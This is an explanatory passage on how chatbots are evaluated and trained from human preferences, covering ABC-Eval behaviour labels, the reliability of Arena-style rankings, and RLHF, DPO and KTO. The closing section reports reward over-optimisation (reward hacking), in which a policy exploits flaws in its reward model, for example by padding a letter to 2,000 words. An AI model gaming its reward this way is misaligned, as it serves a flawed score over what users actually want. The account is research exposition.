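One problem with ratings is that judges have to decide what a word like "consistent" means and how much inconsistency deserves a 3. Finch and colleagues' method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), instead asks judges the simpler question of whether each reply shows a particular behaviour. Its 16 labels cover problems such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong, as well as good behaviour such as responding suitably to the user's emotions. A chatbot's score for each label is the share of its replies given that label, so a chatbot that contradicts itself in 3 of 60 replies scores 5% for self-contradiction.

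To test the method, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, averaging about 30 messages. The students rated each conversation and compared their conversations in pairs. Professional annotators then judged the same conversations in four ways: they applied the behaviour labels, rated each reply from 1 to 5, rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5, and compared conversations in pairs. Before applying the behaviour labels, the annotators practised on three conversations written for training. They saw an explanation whenever they answered incorrectly, and those who made too many mistakes on the last conversation could not continue.

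A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations again. Annotators agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most ratings and comparisons. The training probably helped, so the result supports the whole procedure and not only the yes-or-no questions.

Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could separate at the 5% threshold. The table uses the most sensitive behaviour label for each quality.

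| Quality | Behaviour label | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation | Comparing conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (contradicts itself) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Use of knowledge | 6 (gets facts wrong) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Understanding emotion | 5 (lacks empathy) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | 2 (irrelevant reply) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | No label | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The behaviour labels did best for three of the qualities but had no advantage for relevance. Some of their advantage over whole-conversation ratings may come from having more data, since each chatbot had roughly 480 replies to label but only 32 conversations to rate. Comparisons did poorly, which seems to conflict with the results from BlenderBot. But Finch and colleagues had only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, whereas Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324, and the two studies compared different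 kinds of chatbot.

A measure can also separate systems on something that users hardly care about. Finch and colleagues tested how well the annotators' judgements predicted the quality ratings from the students who had held the conversations. Factual errors separated all six pairs of systems, but measures of knowledge were generally poor predictors of quality. Among the best predictors were violations of common sense, which separated only two pairs. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency also predicted quality. For these, the behaviour labels were generally better predictors than the corresponding ratings, and comparisons were the worst.

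Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in the students' ratings than any other method. A set of 16 labels has more chances to fit the data than seven ratings, but the results for single labels support the same conclusion. Factual errors mattered little in this study, but that may not hold in general, because the students were chatting without a set topic. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine has much more reason to care whether the answer is true.

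### Do the findings hold for current systems?

Every chatbot in these experiments is now obsolete. Finch and colleagues chose theirs in October 2021 and found that about 15–20% of the replies violated common sense. Per-turn comparison did well in the BlenderBot study largely because one chatbot's replies made little sense. If two modern assistants both give sensible replies, that advantage may disappear, and the small remaining differences may be more like those between the two sizes of BlenderBot.

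Some newer studies suggest that the choice of method still matters. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people judged replies in a negotiation exercise. Half of the replies came from a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 and half from a human-written script. At each turn, participants chose the best-fitting reply, and afterwards they rated the same replies.

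The choices and the ratings gave different results. Fewer than half of the participants chose the model's reply at 20 of the 23 turns, with no significant trend over the conversation. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in average ratings of overall quality, but the model's ratings fell over the conversation while the script's rose slightly. A developer would conclude from the choices alone that the model was worse throughout, but might conclude from the ratings alone that it got worse with time. The exercise followed a fixed path, so the model's replies never changed what happened next, and a live conversation might have gone differently.

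Whole conversations remain hard to compare. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers read 175 pairs of dialogues and said which system the user would find more satisfying. They rated 22% of the pairs about the same. When two readers of the same pair both picked a winner, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. People also disagree when they judge one turn at a time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges gave the same label in only about a quarter of cases.

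Crowdworkers may also struggle more when the subject is more demanding. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies from AI assistants on how well they supported the user's ability to make her own decisions. Agreement among the workers was low, and the researchers suspected that the workers lacked relevant knowledge or hadn't spent enough time on the task. Noticing that fluent advice has made a decision for the user takes more thought than noticing that a chatbot has ignored a greeting.

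The case for testing several turns has probably become stronger. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply at the end of a longer conversation with its own reply to an equivalent single request, and finds that handling longer conversations is a distinct ability from handling single requests. Researchers also still use behaviour labelling on newer systems. For *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five doctoral students marked ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour in 1,080 turns, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

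None of these newer studies compares the five BlenderBot methods on current assistants, so they neither confirm nor overturn the old ranking. They do support the broader point that two reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

### Which method suits which question?

If the developer of the letter-writing assistant wants to know which of two versions people prefer overall, comparing whole conversations is a reasonable start, but she should check whether the winner simply wrote more. If she has many versions, end-of-chat ratings are more practical, as long as she tests them all over the same days and corrects for harsh and generous judges. Finch and colleagues favour behaviour labels, but they say that rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. Their annotators took 2.8 minutes to rate a conversation and 4.4 minutes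 to make a comparison.

If she already knows that one version is worse and wants to find where it goes wrong, she needs judgements of individual turns. Choosing between two replies during a live chat is especially good for catching replies that don't fit what the user has just said. Behaviour labels are better for deciding what to fix, because a rise in self-contradiction, unlike a fall in rating from 4.1 to 3.9, gives her engineers something specific to work on. The final set of labels took 15.2 minutes per conversation, over five times as long as a single round of ratings but less than the 19.9 minutes needed to rate every reply on the eight qualities.

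To find out whether real users are satisfied, evaluators can compare users' average ratings over many conversations, but a 4 from one user and a 5 from another don't prove that the second conversation was better. Evaluators also need experts for conversations about medicine or law.

A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot often won't know in advance what kind of difference to expect. Smith and colleagues tried mixing one per-turn choice with every five comparisons of whole self-chats. With this mixture, BlenderBot3B won on humanness 81% of the time against the chatbot with shorter replies, 55% against the smaller one and 65% against the one without fine-tuning. The last figure is only slightly above the 61% from self-chats alone and far below the 93% from per-turn choices. The developer would probably learn more by running a small trial of each method, then spending the rest of her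 budget on whichever best separates her two versions. Using fresh conversations for the final test would keep a lucky trial result from deciding the outcome.

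## How far can a ranking built from human votes be trusted?

Public rankings of chat models are based on the votes of millions of strangers. These votes can separate a good model from a poor one, but the top models' scores are now so close that luck, formatting or a change in who votes can reorder them.

### How often do two people agree?

Suppose two raters read the same 100 pairs of letters to the estranged friend and pick the same letter in 73 of them. Their raw agreement is 73%, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Kappa, which Walker and colleagues used to adjust task success for guessing, makes the same adjustment here:

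κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

The raters' agreement is a little under halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. That 50% baseline holds only when choices are balanced. If both raters pick the longer letter 90% of the time, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs by chance, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

In published preference data, the rate at which people agree on the better reply is mostly between 60% and 80%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found 81%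 agreement, excluding ties, on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.26 and 0.62. All three studies predate current models, and people probably agree less when both replies are good.

If one letter in each pair is better, and the raters are equally good at spotting it, then 73% agreement means that each rater picks it about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Errors at that rate also affect any model trained on the choices, but in a ranking, collecting more votes can largely overcome them.

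### How many votes does a difference need?

Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of finding one that does. For a choice between two systems, the approximate number of comparisons is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, 0.84 comes from the 80% target, 0.25 is the variance of an even yes-or-no choice, and d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. A system that wins 60% of the time has a d of 0.10 and needs about 196 comparisons. A system that wins 55% of the time needs about 784, because halving d quadruples the votes required.

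Smith and colleagues averaged 324 comparisons per pair of chatbots, enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 58%, but not the 54% or 55% that some methods gave for the two sizes of BlenderBot. Finch and colleagues had 32 comparisons per pair, enough only to detect a win rate of roughly 75%. The formula also assumes independent votes, so 784 votes from twenty people provide less evidence than 784 votes from different people.

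### From blind votes to a ranking

The best-known public ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. The Iranian news agency Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) that Arena's main text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes on 21 August 2026.

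On Arena, a user types a request, receives replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena then calculates Bradley–Terry scores from all the votes, counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

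To estimate the uncertainty, Arena has used a method called the bootstrap. It draws votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has a new record of the same size, and then recalculates the scores. After many such rounds, the spread of each model's scores gives a confidence interval. These are some of the places in the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site:

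| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Under the chess rating convention, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the second model 51% of the time and the tenth about 54%. Confirming the leader's 7-point lead over the second model would take about 19,000 votes comparing the two directly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another ranking built from human votes, ranks models with close scores as tied, and one edition has two models tied for first and three tied for third.

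Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is ranked. Companies may test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, and Arena gives them the results privately. At least one model in every pair must be publicly available. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) showed a public model to users more often if its score was high or uncertain. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described a model's chances of being shown as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra exposure for new or leading models. Arena reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

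### Picking the best of many tries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing let companies benefit from luck by publishing only their highest score. If a company submitted 50 identical copies of a model, for example, their scores would differ by chance, and the company could publish the best one. The researchers analysed records of 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

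Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal apparently by the operators, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

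The November ranking allows a rough check of Arena's figure of about 11 points. The leader's interval of ±10 implies a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 50 equal models will on average score 2.25 standard errors above its true score, which is also about 11 points. Arena's figure therefore looks right as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. But Arena also called the effect minimal, and an extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth.

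Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a 38-point gap that is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Arena considers helping a company find its best version to be part of a benchmark's purpose.

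That defence works only if the version that voters prefer is also the better one. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta entered a version of its Maverick model that it had customised for human preference. The ranking's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving a simple answer.

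The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. Arena cited a policy that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had published in March 2024. But Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every company to test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one wasn't entirely clear. Willison objected that companies could still hide the scores of their failed versions. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Fresh votes should remove most of the luck, but not an advantage gained by tailoring a model to Arena's voters.

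### Practising on the voters' questions

Companies can collect the requests that users send to their models on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 29.7% between them. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that an 8.8% figure in the paper left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

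The requests are useful because some of them recur. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
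|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. Arena objected that a language model had judged these replies, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but the result still makes it likely that training on Arena's requests helps with those requests in particular. MMLU is too narrow to show whether the training also helps with conversation elsewhere.

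### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Checking every possible group of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a very low probability to such upsets, so each one lowers the loser's score more than a loss to a strong rival would.

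Huang and colleagues found those two votes by searching for the worst case, so nobody would remove exactly that pair by accident. Using the same search on a set of professional basketball games, they found that removing only 17 of 109,892 results would change the leader. Their finding is strong evidence that the order of nearly equal competitors is fragile, but it doesn't suggest that a model in 40th place might really be the best.

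MT-bench's ranking was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the top model. They suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions helped. However, it compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the gaps between scores are wide.

Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top places in the ranking.

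### Longer replies and tidier formatting

Voters tend to like long replies with headings and lists. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the ranking, found that length influenced votes far more than headings, bold type or lists did. Their correction adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry calculation. With length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w × d)))

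where a and b are the models' scores, d is how much longer A's reply is, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes longer replies and w × d comes to 0.4. A will win 60% of the votes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation would credit A with a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale, whereas the corrected one attributes the wins to length and gives both models the same score. When Arena's team first applied the correction, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Botnation, a chatbot company, reports that the corrected and uncorrected rankings now exist side by side.

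The length correction treats padding and substance alike. A longer letter might include an apology that the shorter one lacks, and subtracting the effect of length would then take away credit the model had earned. The correction also applies the same weight to every request, although extra length is more welcome in an explanation of a war than in an answer about the time.

Arena uses the same technique for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people voting in these chats favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if one of their company's models had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes from May onwards.

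Accuracy is harder to correct for, because a voter may not notice a mistake. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for a reply that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding amateur votes unreliable, and even careful raters can differ on 27% of pairs, but 52% is far higher. Mehr News reports that in 2026 Arena added a separate measure that checks the factual claims in replies.

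### Who votes, and what they ask

Arena's users are self-selected. Singh and colleagues say they lean towards software developers, and report that one set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of requests also changes over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

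Such a shift is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model because it gives each system one score for all conditions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. When they removed D before the second task became common, the final ranking changed, because D's earlier losses still counted and it could no longer offset them with wins on the second task. They also found that 205 of the 243 models on the real site had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of models it has withdrawn from comparisons.

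*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions, not performance in long tasks with serious consequences. This is reasonable for votes on two short replies. It fits less well with the comparisons Arena now makes in the middle of existing chats, or with its separate ranking for agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Arena introduced that ranking in June 2026, and it uses signs such as retries and corrections. Even with both changes, Arena doesn't learn what happens outside the chat, such as whether the woman's friend wrote back.

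### Error and taste

However many votes there are, Bradley–Terry scores can't distinguish indifference from opposed tastes. Imagine that 58% of voters choose a short letter over a long one. Perhaps everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the short letter with a probability of 58%. Or perhaps 60% of people like short letters and choose them nine times in ten, while the other 40% choose them one time in ten (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). The two situations look the same until someone judges the pair twice:

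| | Everyone nearly indifferent | Two groups with different tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the short letter | 58% | 58% |
| Two strangers agree | 51% | 51% |
| One person makes the same choice twice | 51% | 82% |

Low agreement between different people is therefore poor evidence that they are careless. To test for carelessness, researchers need the same person to judge the same item more than once, far enough apart that she won't remember her first answer.

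For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, they rated replies from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers found that people from different backgrounds raised different subjects and preferred different models, so the choice of participants affected which model ranked highest. But because participants wrote their own messages, some of the differences between groups may come from their questions rather than their tastes.

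An average ranking estimates which model would win more votes from the people who use the site, on the questions they ask. If the group that likes short letters shrank from 60% of voters to 45%, the short letter's share would fall from 58% to 46%, and it would lose first place even though no one had changed their mind. With 58% of the vote, the short letter leads by about 56 points on Arena's scale, twice the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. But someone in the group that prefers long letters who trusted that lead would get the letter she likes less nine times in ten.

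## How does a system learn from choices between two answers?

The votes used to rank finished models can also help train new ones. RLHF fits a reward model to such choices, and the reward model can then score replies that nobody has judged. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model but pursue much the same objective. With either approach, the policy may score better against an imperfect imitation of human judgement while people find its replies less satisfying.

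### Fitting a reward model

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. Christiano and colleagues had used human choices to train simulated robots and Atari players in 2017, and InstructGPT applied the idea to a wide range of written requests. Roughly 40 contractors first wrote good replies, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised stage covered about 13,000 requests, and the later stages started from the resulting model.

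The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written replies to each request. Ranking four replies yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so this is a quick way to collect choices. The rankings covered about 33,000 requests.

The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a request and a reply. Training fits these numbers to the contractors' choices with the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the training program calculates

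loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of the gap between two scores. If the reward model gives a warm letter 1.2 and a stiff letter 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance of choosing the warm letter is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor did choose it and 1.31 if she chose the stiff one. Adding up the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the parameters with the lowest total loss are those that make the whole set of choices most likely.

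Pairs from one ranking overlap because each reply appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training data too closely and predicted new choices less well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one request together and averaging their losses.

The resulting reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other, but a reward model that always identified the better reply could match about 84% of their choices.

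### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the last stage, the policy writes replies to new requests and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used about 31,000 requests here, with no human labels. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

In this formula, x is the request and y is a reply from the policy. The policy's probability of giving that reply is π(y | x), and the starting model's is π₀(y | x). The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the starting model to give the reply. Its average over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. The constant β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

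Suppose that the starting model can write only the warm letter or the stiff one, with equal probability, and that their rewards are 1 and 0. A policy that writes the warm letter 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. Its drift is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.037, and an even stronger shift towards the warm letter would increase the net gain. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which cancels nearly all of the gain. The best compromise is then to write the warm letter about 73% of the time.

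*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for replies fairly similar to those it learned from, so the penalty keeps the policy close to those replies. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

InstructGPT's policy learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage but limits how far each update can move the policy. This training made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of these losses by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well.

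In the main test, contractors preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. These figures include the benefit of imitating the contractors' own replies. InstructGPT was also preferred about 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitation, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

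Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of a few people. But Ouyang and colleagues say it learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's RLHF Book describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. Imitation teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities hard to specify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks a program can check.

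### Removing the separate reward model

Training with PPO can be unstable, and it takes a lot of computation because the policy has to keep generating new replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, using a mathematical link between a reward and the best policy for that reward.

For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

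π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example of the two letters with β at 1, the warm letter's probability is 0.5 × 2.718 / (0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1), which gives the 73% found earlier.

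We can show that no other policy does better by using the formula to rewrite r in the objective. The average for a request becomes β × log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The objective is therefore highest only when π equals π*.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because a language model has far too many possible replies. But solving the formula for the reward gives

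r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies in a pair answer the same request, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels. That leaves

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

where s is the log-ratio log(π / π₀), a measure of how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. DPO's loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of this probability, just as for a reward model. The difference is that lowering the loss now changes the policy directly. In effect the policy serves as its own reward model, with β × s as the score.

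For example, with β at 0.1, the chosen letter in a pair might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as under the starting model. The rejected letter might have a log-ratio of −1, making it about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

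The next update makes the chosen letter more likely and the rejected one less likely. A weight scales the update according to how wrong the current prediction is. Here the weight is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, but it would be 0.574 if the margin were −0.3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

For the predicted probability of this choice to reach 73%, the gap between the log-ratios would have to be 10. The relative odds of the two letters would then have changed by a factor of about 22,000. Because the probability of a letter is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this takes a change of only about 5% per token in a letter of 200 tokens.

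A weakness of this loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 produce the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, even though the chosen letter in the first case has become less likely than it was at the start. The lost probability must then have gone to other replies, which the comparison did not cover.

In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. The language model GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on conversation was weaker. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the basic model it came from, so they compared DPO with a method that picked the best of 128 replies, and the two did about equally well. All the models had at most about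 6 billion parameters. DPO's practical advantages are easier to establish. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### Learning from single good or bad labels

Most users never see two drafts side by side. The woman with the letter may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply, but DPO and ordinary reward models can't use that click without a second reply to compare. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

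With s again standing for the log-ratio, the loss is

w × (1 − σ(β × (s − z))) for a good reply

w × (1 − σ(β × (z − s))) for a bad reply

Here w is a weight and z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted on average. Suppose β is 0.1 and both w and z are 1. A good letter with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475, and a bad letter with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.450. Training lowers both losses by pushing the log-ratios of good replies above z and those of bad replies below it. If the policy drifts in a crude way that makes a good reply more likely, z rises too and cancels the gain, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes good replies.

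The weights help when one label is much more common than the other. With one good reply for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good reply 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. They discarded 90% of the good examples before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the model still did better than one trained by DPO on the full set of pairs.

KTO also limits the influence of wrong labels. If the policy assigns an extremely low probability to a reply labelled "good", σ is almost flat at that point and the example barely changes the parameters. This helps when somebody has clicked the wrong button. But KTO treats a correct label on an unusual reply the same way, so it may fail to learn from some of the hardest examples.

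Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, usually with GPT-4 as the judge. The gap was sometimes small. In one test, they trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one reply per request, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons with human-approved replies, against 60% for the DPO model, and the margins of error overlapped.

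Most of the labels in these experiments came from splitting pairs, with the chosen reply counted as good and the rejected one as bad. A rejected reply may have been nearly as good as the chosen one, so the labels were cruder than the choices they came from. It is impressive that KTO still worked, but the experiments don't show how well it learns from ordinary users' clicks. Researchers have since applied KTO elsewhere, as in *MR-Align* (2025), which uses it to improve the factual accuracy of models that reason before answering.

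### When measured reward rises and true reward falls

A reward model trained on people's choices will make mistakes, and a policy trained to score well on it will exploit some of them. Suppose judges compared drafts of a letter to an estranged friend, all between 100 and 300 words long, and usually chose the longer one. The reward model could reasonably learn to give longer letters higher scores. The policy might then write a 2,000-word letter, which would score very well even though the friend wouldn't want to read it.

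Over-optimisation is difficult to measure with people because it requires fresh human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised replies against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

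They optimised with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n replies and the one the reward model scores highest is returned. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it does change the distribution of replies. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the policy's original one is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

At first the measured reward and the true reward rose together. Then the true reward levelled off and fell while the measured reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true reward:

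Best-of-n: d × (u − v × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (u − v × log d)

The constants u and v depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, u describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and v describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If u is 1 and v is 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward is 0.8 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and returns to its starting value of zero at a distance of 5.

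Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 and confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. They also found that larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher true reward and gained less from training, but it reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

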